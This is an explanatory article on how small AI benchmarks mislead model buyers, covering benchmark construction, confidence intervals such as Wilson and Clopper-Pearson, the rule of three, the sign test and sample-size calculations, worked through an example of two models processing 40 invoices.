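# How small benchmarks mislead the choice of an AI model, and how to choose by testing on your own work

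## What does a benchmark score tell someone who is choosing a model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI models. The models are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text. They can also operate other software if someone connects them to it. A firm that wants a language model for some job has hundreds to choose from and can try only a few, so it tends to look up which one leads a benchmark. This is reasonable, within limits. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

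A buyer usually finds a table of percentages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, compares five models on fourteen benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks from scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1%. The table doesn't give margins of error or the number of tasks in each benchmark. A reader has to know how these scores are produced to judge how much the 6.5-point difference matters.

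### How a benchmark produces a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, tests how well models work at a computer's command line. It has 66 tasks. Each *task* is a job with set inputs and a set standard of success, such as repairing a faulty program so that it passes a given set of checks.

The model works on the task through a *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its prompts, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and sets limits. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a time limit of eight hours per task, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

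A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task. A model can pass a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers who build such tests, describes this as a success rate for each task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. A single run of the second task is as likely to fail as to pass. Many testers therefore run every task several times, and Terminal-Bench's instructions specify five runs.

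Each run then has to be marked as passed or failed. Terminal-Bench does this with a program that runs a set of tests on whatever the model has produced. Marking by program is fast and cheap, as Anthropic points out, but it can fail a correct answer in an unexpected form. When no program can mark the work, testers use human experts, who are slow and expensive, or a *model judge*, a language model that marks the outputs of other models and needs checking against human marks.

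A model's *pass rate* is the share of its runs that pass, and a leaderboard ranks models by it. On the October 2026 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 64.8%, which works out to 214 passes in 330 runs (five runs of each of 66 tasks). Snorkel AI is a data company that sponsors the benchmark. Some publishers also average scores over several benchmarks. For example, the Intelligence Index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks that gives each model a single number.

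A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software through which the model works. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which models build financial spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% (16 tasks) when it works through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 7.9% (8 tasks) when it works through ChatGPT. Some of the gap may be luck, since Astra passed so few tasks with either product, but a buyer who plans to use the model through one of them would be unwise to rely on a score from the other.

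The choice of tasks matters even more. When Terminal-Bench's developers replaced version 2.1 with the harder version 3.0 in July 2026, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. The developers wanted tasks that would separate the best models from the rest. With the same aim, they dropped several tasks for version 4.0, including two *saturated* ones, which every model in the latest generation had solved five times out of five. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to compare models, but it removes most of the easy work from the test, so a pass rate of 34% doesn't measure the share of ordinary command-line work that a model can do.

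### These tasks, or tasks like them

The 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench matter mainly as a sample of a much larger body of work, just as exam questions are a sample of a subject. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, part of the technical manual for a family of American school tests, makes this assumption explicit. It treats each test form as a sample of the content, and pupils of the same ability should get the same result whichever questions they receive.

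*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the corresponding step in machine learning. A researcher measures a model's average error on the test items and uses it to infer the expected error, which is the average error on new items from the same source. Among other conditions, this inference is sound only if the developers did not train the model on the test items and there are enough items for the measured average to be close to the expected error. The second condition is the main concern when a benchmark has only a few dozen tasks.

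Benchmark tasks are also a "sample" only in a loose sense. A pollster can draw names at random from a register of voters, but no register of command-line tasks exists, so benchmark makers invite people to propose tasks and then pick the good ones. The larger population is hypothetical and consists of all the tasks that the same process might have produced. Calculations of uncertainty usually make the generous assumption that the actual tasks are a random draw from that population.

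*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) names two quantities that people tend to confuse when they see a single percentage. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of tasks, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential tasks similar to those.

A buyer usually needs the second. Suppose that a firm wants a model to turn supplier invoices into database records, and that it tests the candidates on last month's invoices, which its clerks have already entered by hand. It has no further use for those particular records. It wants to know how each model will handle the invoices that arrive next month, and that is a question about generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy would be enough if the test contained the whole of the work, as it might for a firm with forty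 standing jobs that run unchanged every night. Few purchases are like that. (With a public benchmark the buyer has a further gap to cross, since even the wider population behind the benchmark may look little like the firm's own work.)

Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If two models attempt each of ten tasks a thousand times, and one always passes the same eight while the other always passes the same seven, their benchmark accuracies certainly differ. But the whole difference may come from one task that happened to suit the first model, and ten other tasks of the same kind could easily reverse the order. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It points out that some pairs may show a statistically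 significant difference (one larger than chance would readily produce) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

If someone repeatedly tested the same model on fresh sets of tasks from the same supply, the pass rates would scatter by chance around the true value. The *standard error* is the typical size of that scatter, and a tester can estimate it from a single test. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured pass rate, and it is wider when the standard error is larger. Over many repeated tests, a stated share of these ranges (usually 95%) would contain the true value, though any one of them may miss it.

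Both terms depend on what counts as repeating the test. If it means running the same tasks again, only the model's own inconsistency changes the pass rate. If it means drawing new tasks, the selection of tasks changes it too, which is why NIST gets wider intervals for generalized accuracy. Published margins often cover only the first kind of variation. Snorkel AI reports Opus 5.5's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 64.8% ± 3.1 and explains that the margin reflects variation from run to run. That margin applies only to these 66 tasks, so anyone predicting how the model would do on other command-line tasks of similar difficulty should allow for more than 3.1 points.

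### Why useful tests are often small

Adding tasks could make a score more trustworthy, and some benchmarks have thousands. AA-Omniscience, one of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, has 3,000 questions, each with an answer that a grader can check quickly. Benchmarks that give a model long pieces of work have far fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70. AA-Briefcase, in which models work through the files of simulated business projects, has 91. OSWorld 2.0, which tests models that operate a computer through its screen, has 108, according to Snorkel AI.

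Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so each is worth about 1.4 percentage points. The 6.5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore a difference of between four and five tasks.

Writing the tasks takes a lot of work. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes the 89 tasks of version 2.0, each with its own computing environment, human-written solution and set of tests. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's developers drew on more than a hundred contributors and reviewers and ended up with 74 tasks. Specialists in the relevant field checked whether each task was realistic and whether its instructions matched its tests. Before accepting a task, the developers also had AI agents attempt it and had others try to cheat at it. They still found faults once the tasks were in use, and repaired 19 of them for version 4.0. In the accompanying post, they call building a benchmark from scratch "enormously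 challenging".

Running the tasks is the other expense, and it recurs with every new model. According to Snorkel AI, a full evaluation on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost between about $100 and $9,600, depending on the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task across the index. At that rate, running 1,000 tasks once would cost about $26,500 for a single model, and running them three times would cost about $80,000. Comparing five models at similar rates would cost five times as much. Short, simple tasks cost much less to run, but someone still has to establish the right answer to each one before the test can begin.

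A small test can be enough when the differences it has to detect are large. Anthropic advises engineers who are starting to build an AI product to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects that a few tasks can reveal. Anthropic adds that more mature products may need larger and harder tests, because the remaining effects are smaller. A buyer choosing between two good models is closer to the second situation, since both models will pass most of the tasks the firm gives them.

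### Forty invoices

The firm with the supplier invoices has two candidates, A and B, and a test of its own. Its clerks pick 40 past invoices and check by hand that the database record for each is correct. A model passes an invoice if its record matches the checked one in every field: supplier, invoice number, date, amounts and tax. Each model runs once on each invoice, in the same harness.

A passes 36 invoices and B passes 38. Because both models worked on the same 40, the firm can also see how their results overlap:

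| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 35 | 1 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 1 |

B's pass rate is 95% and A's is 90%, so B made half as many errors. If the firm handles 1,000 invoices a month and both rates hold, its clerks will have 50 records to correct with B and 100 with A. That would be a good reason to choose B, but the two models had the same result on 36 of the 40 invoices. B's lead comes entirely from the other four, of which B passed three and A passed one.

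Is B better than A on this firm's invoices? Should the firm buy B if it is slower or costs more per invoice?

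## How uncertain is a pass rate measured on a few dozen tasks?

Model B passed 38 of the firm's 40 invoices, a pass rate of 95%, but another 40 invoices from the same pile might have given 90% or 100%. Before comparing the two models, the firm needs to know how far each measured rate could be from the rate it would see over thousands of invoices. The formula most people learn for estimating this gap works badly on small tests with high pass rates, which is the kind of test a buyer usually has.

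### The standard error

Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the model's true pass rate, meaning the chance that it passes a randomly drawn invoice on a single run. The average result is then *p*. A pass lies 1 − *p* above that average and occurs with probability *p*, and a failure lies *p* below it and occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of one result (its average squared distance from the mean) is therefore

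$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes on *n* tasks has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of passes by *n* to get a pass rate divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true *p* is unknown, so people usually substitute the measured rate. For A, which passed 36 of 40 tasks, this gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. For B, it gives 3.4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because *n* is under a square root.

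Because each invoice is run once, the standard error covers both chance in which invoices were chosen and the model's inconsistency from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance into these two parts. The standard error therefore applies to the model's accuracy on similar invoices in general, not just the 40 tested. It also assumes that the invoices are independent, and 40 invoices from only five suppliers would give less information than 40 from different suppliers.

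The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. The central limit theorem states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For A, the interval runs from 80.7% to 99.3%.

The same arithmetic applies to public benchmarks. A model that attempted each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 once and passed 43 would score 65%, with a margin of 11.5 points either way. The leaderboard's margin is 3.1 points, but it covers only run-to-run variation.

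Readers of published charts also need to check what the error bars show. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ian Arawjo, most AI developers who include error bars make them one standard error long in each direction. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and the reader has to roughly double its length to get a 95% interval.

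### What goes wrong near 100%

If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the measured rate *p* is 1, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes any lower true pass rate. Yet a model with a true pass rate of 90% would pass all 20 tasks about 12% of the time.

With 19 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, even though a pass rate can't exceed 100%. B's interval has the same fault and runs from 88.2% to 101.8%. On any test of 14 or more tasks, the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the model fails one, two or three of them.

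Cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't fix it, because the lower limit is wrong too. The formula calculates the margin of error from the measured rate. When a lucky test raises that rate, it also shrinks the margin, often leaving the interval too narrow to include the true rate. Suppose a model would pass 98% of all the firm's invoices. It has a 45% chance of passing all 40 in the test, and whenever it does, the interval shrinks to the single value 100% and misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about 55% of the time.

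A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated the usual interval's exact coverage for many test sizes and true rates in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), and found it erratic even in tests that look large. When the true rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 tasks but 91.9% with 40. With 100 tasks, coverage falls from 95.2% to 91.1% when the true rate rises from 10.6% to 10.7%.

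The most striking example is an event that happens 0.5% of the time, such as a rare failure. Coverage rises slowly with the size of the test to 94.5% at 591 tasks, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because failures come in whole numbers. After exactly one failure in 591 tasks, the interval for the failure rate just reaches 0.5%. After one failure in 592, it only reaches 0.4997%, so the interval from any 592-task test with exactly one failure misses the true value.

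Textbooks often allow the usual interval if the test has at least five passes and five failures, or in some versions ten of each. A, with four failures, and B, with two, both fall short. Brown and colleagues found these rules unreliable. A test of 40 tasks with a true pass rate of 50% easily satisfies them, yet the interval's coverage is only 91.9%.

### Three better intervals

The **Wilson interval**, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal distribution but drops the measured rate from the standard error. It takes each possible true rate in turn, works out the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the measured result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For A, a true rate of 80% would give a standard error of 6.3 points, so the measured 90% is 1.6 standard errors away and 80% stays in. A true rate of 75% would put the result 2.2 standard errors away, so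 75% is out. Solving for the two rates exactly on the boundary gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96. For A this comes to 86.5% ± 9.5 points, and for B to 91.1% ± 7.6. The centre of each interval lies below the measured rate, because there is more room for the true rate to be lower than to be higher. For a perfect score the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which for 20 out of 20 is 20/23.84, or 83.9%.

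The **Clopper-Pearson interval**, from 1934, does without the normal distribution and uses the exact probabilities of each number of passes. If the model passed *x* tasks out of *n*, the lower limit *L* is the true rate at which a result of *x* or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit *U* is the rate at which *x* or fewer would have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

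For 20 passes out of 20, the lower limit *L* satisfies *L*²⁰ = 0.025, so it is 83.2%. The upper limit is 100%, since no true rate is too high to produce a perfect score. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually somewhat wider than it needs to be.

A **Bayesian interval** starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate was before the test. The simplest choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *x* passes in *n* tasks, the plausibility of each rate *p* is proportional to *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ. This is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

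$$p \sim \text{Beta}(x+1,\; n-x+1)$$

The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of this distribution at each end. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.025, *x*+1, *n*−*x*+1) gives the lower limit, and replacing 0.025 with 0.975 gives the upper limit. This is a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if you accept the prior.

| 95% interval | 20 of 20 | A: 36 of 40 | B: 38 of 40 |
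|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% to 100% | 80.7% to 99.3% | 88.2% to 101.8% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.9% to 96.0% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 76.3% to 97.2% | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 76.9% to 95.9% | 83.5% to 98.5% |

The last three rows differ by at most 1.3 points, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the first. For tests of 40 tasks or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior. For larger tests, they suggest an easily remembered shortcut, which is to add two passes and two failures to the results and then use the usual formula. They consider this much better than the usual interval on small tests too. For A, the shortcut gives 38 out of 44 and an interval from 76.2% to 96.5%.

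The Wilson intervals are wide enough that the clerks could have to correct anywhere from 40 to 231 of every 1,000 records with A, and from 14 to 165 with B. The ranges overlap a great deal, but the overlap alone doesn't show which model is better, because comparing the models invoice by invoice uses information that the separate intervals don't include.

### No failures: the rule of three

A perfect score is common when good models take short tests, and it has a rule of its own. If a model's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

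$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors have used this *rule of three* for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that an operation is safe. The paper gives the formula for groups of more than 30 patients. In smaller groups, 3/*n* is a little too high, and the exact expression is easy to calculate.

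If a model passed all 40 of the firm's invoices, its true failure rate could be as high as 7.2% (the rule gives 7.5%), or about 72 wrong records in every 1,000. A perfect score on this test therefore wouldn't establish even a 95% pass rate. For 20 out of 20, the failure rate could be as high as 13.9%, so the lower limit on the pass rate is 86.1%. That limit is higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 83.2% because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each.

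The rule also applies to parts of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule can set limits on side effects within one age group or sex. If eight of the firm's 40 invoices are in a foreign currency and a model passes all eight, its failure rate on foreign invoices could still be as high as 31% under the exact formula.

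A buyer can also use the formula to work out how many tasks it takes to demonstrate a given reliability. Demonstrating a pass rate of at least 90% takes 29 tasks without a failure, and 95% takes 59. Demonstrating 99% takes 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, and 99.9% takes 2,995. If the model fails one task, demonstrating 99% takes 473 tasks.

A model has to be considerably better than 99% to be likely to demonstrate a 99% pass rate on a test of 299 tasks, which requires passing every task. A model whose true pass rate is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of doing so, which is how the number 299 was chosen. A model with a true rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance.

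### How often do the intervals contain the true rate?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods by simulation, where the true pass rate is known, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). They used each method to calculate intervals from every test, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers, and the results hardly changed.

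The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every test size, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. At 100 tasks, they contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded it.

Switching to a Wilson or Bayesian interval gives the buyer a more precise answer than keeping the usual method with a multiplier larger than 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for any given level of actual coverage, the usual intervals were wider than the Wilson and Bayesian ones.

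They also tried the *bootstrap*, which many evaluation tools use. It draws many new samples from the test results, allowing repeats, and measures how much the pass rate varies among them. It did about as badly as the usual interval. If a model has passed every task, every new sample also consists entirely of passes, so the interval again has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues found these failures in published results from a 20-question LangChain benchmark, in which a model has to type out strings of letters by calling 26 software tools, one for each letter. The usual formula gave some models, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, intervals that had no width or extended outside the range from 0% to 100%. The same happened with results from a 15-question mathematics competition. The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals stayed within the range and had sensible widths.

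Drawing true rates evenly between 0% and 100% favors the usual interval, because it includes many middling rates and relatively few near 100%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten points of 0% or 100%. Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of large benchmarks, treating the full benchmark score as the true rate. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

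| Tasks | Usual, simulated results | Wilson, simulated results | Usual, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

These are averages, and coverage varies with the true rate. In the worst combination of test size and true rate in Arawjo's simulations, the usual interval contained the true rate 16.6% of the time, the Wilson interval 90.8% and the Clopper-Pearson interval 95.0%. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results. A company that has to guarantee a customer a minimum pass rate might prefer Clopper-Pearson, which gives a slightly wider interval but ensures a minimum level of coverage.

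### Does the usual method suffice?

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem and printing them beneath every score, along with the number of questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, because the theorem applies to any test with "a large number of questions" and scores of finite variance. Miller's method is easy to explain and, unlike the Wilson interval, works when answers can earn partial marks. Miller illustrates it with invented scores on three real benchmarks of 5,000, 2,500 and 164 questions.

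The disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is largely about how many questions a test needs before the usual method is safe. They agree that it works with thousands of questions, but object to using it on the smaller, specialised tests that have become common as models master the big, simple ones. They reply to defenders of the usual method that a tester can rarely tell in advance whether a test is large enough for the method's assumptions to hold. The alternatives are just as easy to apply, do no worse on large tests and do much better on small ones. They deliberately avoid naming an exact threshold, although the full title of their paper warns against using the method with fewer than "a few hundred" data points.

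Their case is convincing for a buyer with a few dozen tasks. The dispute hardly matters for large tests. If B had passed 950 invoices out of 1,000, the usual interval would run from 93.6% to 96.4% and the Wilson interval from 93.5% to 96.2%. For tests between these sizes, the reliability of the usual interval depends on the pass rate as well as the number of tasks. In Arawjo's samples from real benchmarks, the usual interval had almost exact coverage at 100 tasks, but the example of 592 tasks from Brown and colleagues shows that rare failures can make it unreliable on a much larger test. Someone who always uses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results doesn't have to work out whether the usual interval is reliable for their test.

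### The choice of prior

One objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on a prior that somebody has to choose. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the test results determine the interval, rather than the tester's expectations. They also tested cases where this prior describes reality poorly, such as when nearly all models have true pass rates around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew, and their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the usual method's.

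The objection is strongest when a model has not failed at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that priors meant to be neutral can then lead to conflicting advice. For the 20 passes out of 20, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/22, or about 45 wrong records in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, which Brown and colleagues recommend, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%, and gives 0.5/21, or about 24 in 1,000. It also raises the lower limit on the pass rate from 83.9% to 88.3%. The choice of prior matters much less once a test includes a few failures. For A's 36 passes out of 40, the expected number of wrong records in 1,000 is 119 with the uniform prior and 110 with the Jeffreys prior.

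The 2002 paper recommends putting real knowledge into the prior, on the principle that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A firm that had already processed thousands of similar invoices with an earlier version of the same model would have such knowledge, and would lose useful information by ignoring it. Bowyer and colleagues object that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary prior biases the result. This bias is a particular danger when a firm is choosing between suppliers, because a prior that favours the better-known one could settle the choice before any invoices are tested. With only 40 invoices, the firm would do better to give both models the same neutral prior and report its earlier experience separately.

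## How many tasks does it take to tell two good models apart?

Models A and B had different results on only four of the firm's 40 invoices. B passed three of these and A passed one. Only these *discordant* tasks help show which model is better, because tasks on which both models agree "carry no information about a difference between them" (*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, 2026).

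In a *paired comparison*, you compare the two models' results on each task rather than their totals. If A and B had worked on different sets of 40 invoices, one might have done better only because its invoices were easier to read. With the same 40, both have to read the same smudged scans.

### The sign test

If A and B were equally good, each discordant invoice would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. Four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes, and in five of them B wins at least three tosses. The firm had no reason beforehand to expect B to be better, so it should also count the five outcomes in which A wins at least three. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1, called the *p-value*, is therefore 10/16, or 0.625. By convention, people call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

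For *d* discordant tasks, of which the less successful model wins *m*, the calculation is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{d}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{d}$$

(An even split has a p-value of 1.) This is the *sign test*, also called the exact form of McNemar's test when the results are passes and failures. In Excel, `=2*BINOM.DIST(1,4,0.5,TRUE)` gives the firm's p-value. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) compares a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama word by word and calculates its p-values with a single function in the Python library SciPy.

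Some software replaces the exact calculation with an approximation that divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. This is risky when there are few discordant tasks. For a split of 5 to 0, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.025, while the exact value is 0.0625. A standard correction, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence* applies, gives 0.074.

Five discordant tasks are too few for a significant result, even if the same model wins all of them. If it wins six out of six, the p-value is 0.031. If one model wins a single discordant task, the other needs eight wins for significance. It needs ten wins against two, and twelve against three.

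For the difference to be significant, the weaker model therefore has to fail at least six tasks that the stronger one passes. A failed only four invoices, so even a perfect score for B would have left the p-value at 0.125. If a model passes at least 35 of 40 tasks, no rival can do significantly better on the same test. On a test of 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, that threshold is 61.

The tasks on which the models agree help show how large the difference is. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 tasks, in which only the first method succeeds on eight, only the second succeeds on one, and the two agree on the other 11. The p-value is 0.039 and the gap in success rates is 35 percentage points. If the methods had also agreed on another 1,980 tasks, the p-value would be the same but the gap would be only 0.35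 points, which might not be worth paying for.

The exact test is arguably too strict. With six discordant tasks, it wrongly finds a difference between equal models 3.1% of the time instead of the permitted 5%, and with fewer than six it never finds one. A variant called *mid-p* counts only half the probability of the observed result. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated tests of 500 tasks and found that mid-p's false-alarm rate stayed within one percentage point of 5%, while the exact test was about three points less likely to detect a real difference. The choice matters little for a small test. Mid-p lowers the minimum number of discordant tasks from six to five, and the firm's p-value from 0.63 to 0.38.

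### How likely is a test to detect a real difference?

A p-value of 0.63 doesn't show that A and B are equally good, because the test may have been too small to reveal a difference. A test's *power* is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose the 40 invoices were exactly representative of all the firm's invoices. B would then pass 95% of all invoices and A 90%. On 7.5% of invoices only B would pass, and on 2.5% only A would. If the firm tested both models on a new random set of 40, the sign test would show a significant difference only about 3% of the time, even though B is better.

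Even that one success would lead the firm to overestimate the advantage. The smallest significant lead on a 40-task test is a 6-to-0 split, or 15 points, which is three times the true gap of 5 points.

*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle authorisation, has only 45 scenarios for each comparison and warns readers about this problem. It shades a result green if the gap is at least as large as the test could detect 80% of the time, and yellow if the gap is smaller but still statistically significant.

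A large test can also give a borderline result. Kotawala compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Their scores differed by 0.46 points. The approximate form of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact form gave 0.054, so the difference was significant at the 0.05 level under one form but not the other. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about twice as many questions.

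### The sample-size formula

A test needs enough tasks to make the standard error of the gap between the two pass rates small compared with the gap itself. For a significant result, the measured gap has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short half the time. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. The true gap must therefore be at least about 2.8 standard errors.

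If each model works on its own separate set of *n* tasks, the variances of the two pass rates add up. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

For pass rates of 90% and 95%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the test needs about 430 tasks for each model. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300. Because the gap is squared, a gap one-fifth as large would need 25 times as many tasks if the variance stayed the same, but the variance is lower here, so the increase is only about fivefold.

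Miller gives a more general formula for two models that work on the same questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

*δ* is the gap to be detected, and the two *z* values are the usual 1.96 and 0.84. *ω*² measures how much the difference between the two models' chances of passing varies from question to question. The *σ*² terms measure how much each model's results vary from run to run, and averaging over *K* runs reduces this variation.

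In Miller's example, the gap is 3 points, *ω*² is 1/9, and each model gets the same score every time it answers a given question. The formula gives about 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

The figure of 1/9 is a mistake. Miller assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, so about 727 questions are needed. A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of one-third.

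The assumption of perfect consistency matters much more. With the same even spread of difficulty and one run per question, each *σ*² is 1/6, and the number of questions needed rises from 969 to nearly 3,900. But the variance is lower when both models are good, because few tasks are then of middling difficulty. Telling 95% from 98%, also a gap of 3 points, takes about 590 tasks per model even without pairing. A thousand questions is a reasonable target for a general-purpose benchmark, but a buyer should use its own expected pass rates in the formula.

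### How much does pairing save?

When two models attempt the same tasks once each, the formula becomes simpler. On each task the difference between their results is 1, −1 or 0. The average of its square is the share of tasks that are discordant, *d*, and subtracting the squared gap gives the variance:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For the same gap between two models, a test needs fewer tasks if the models fail many of the same ones. They then disagree on fewer tasks, and a larger share of those disagreements favours the better model. The table shows how many tasks are needed for 80% power, depending on how many of the better model's failures the weaker model shares.

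| True pass rates | Failures unrelated | Half of the better model's failures shared | All of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 149 | 71 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 306 | 149 |
| 95% and 98% | 585 | 428 | 254 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,315 | 1,562 | 777 |

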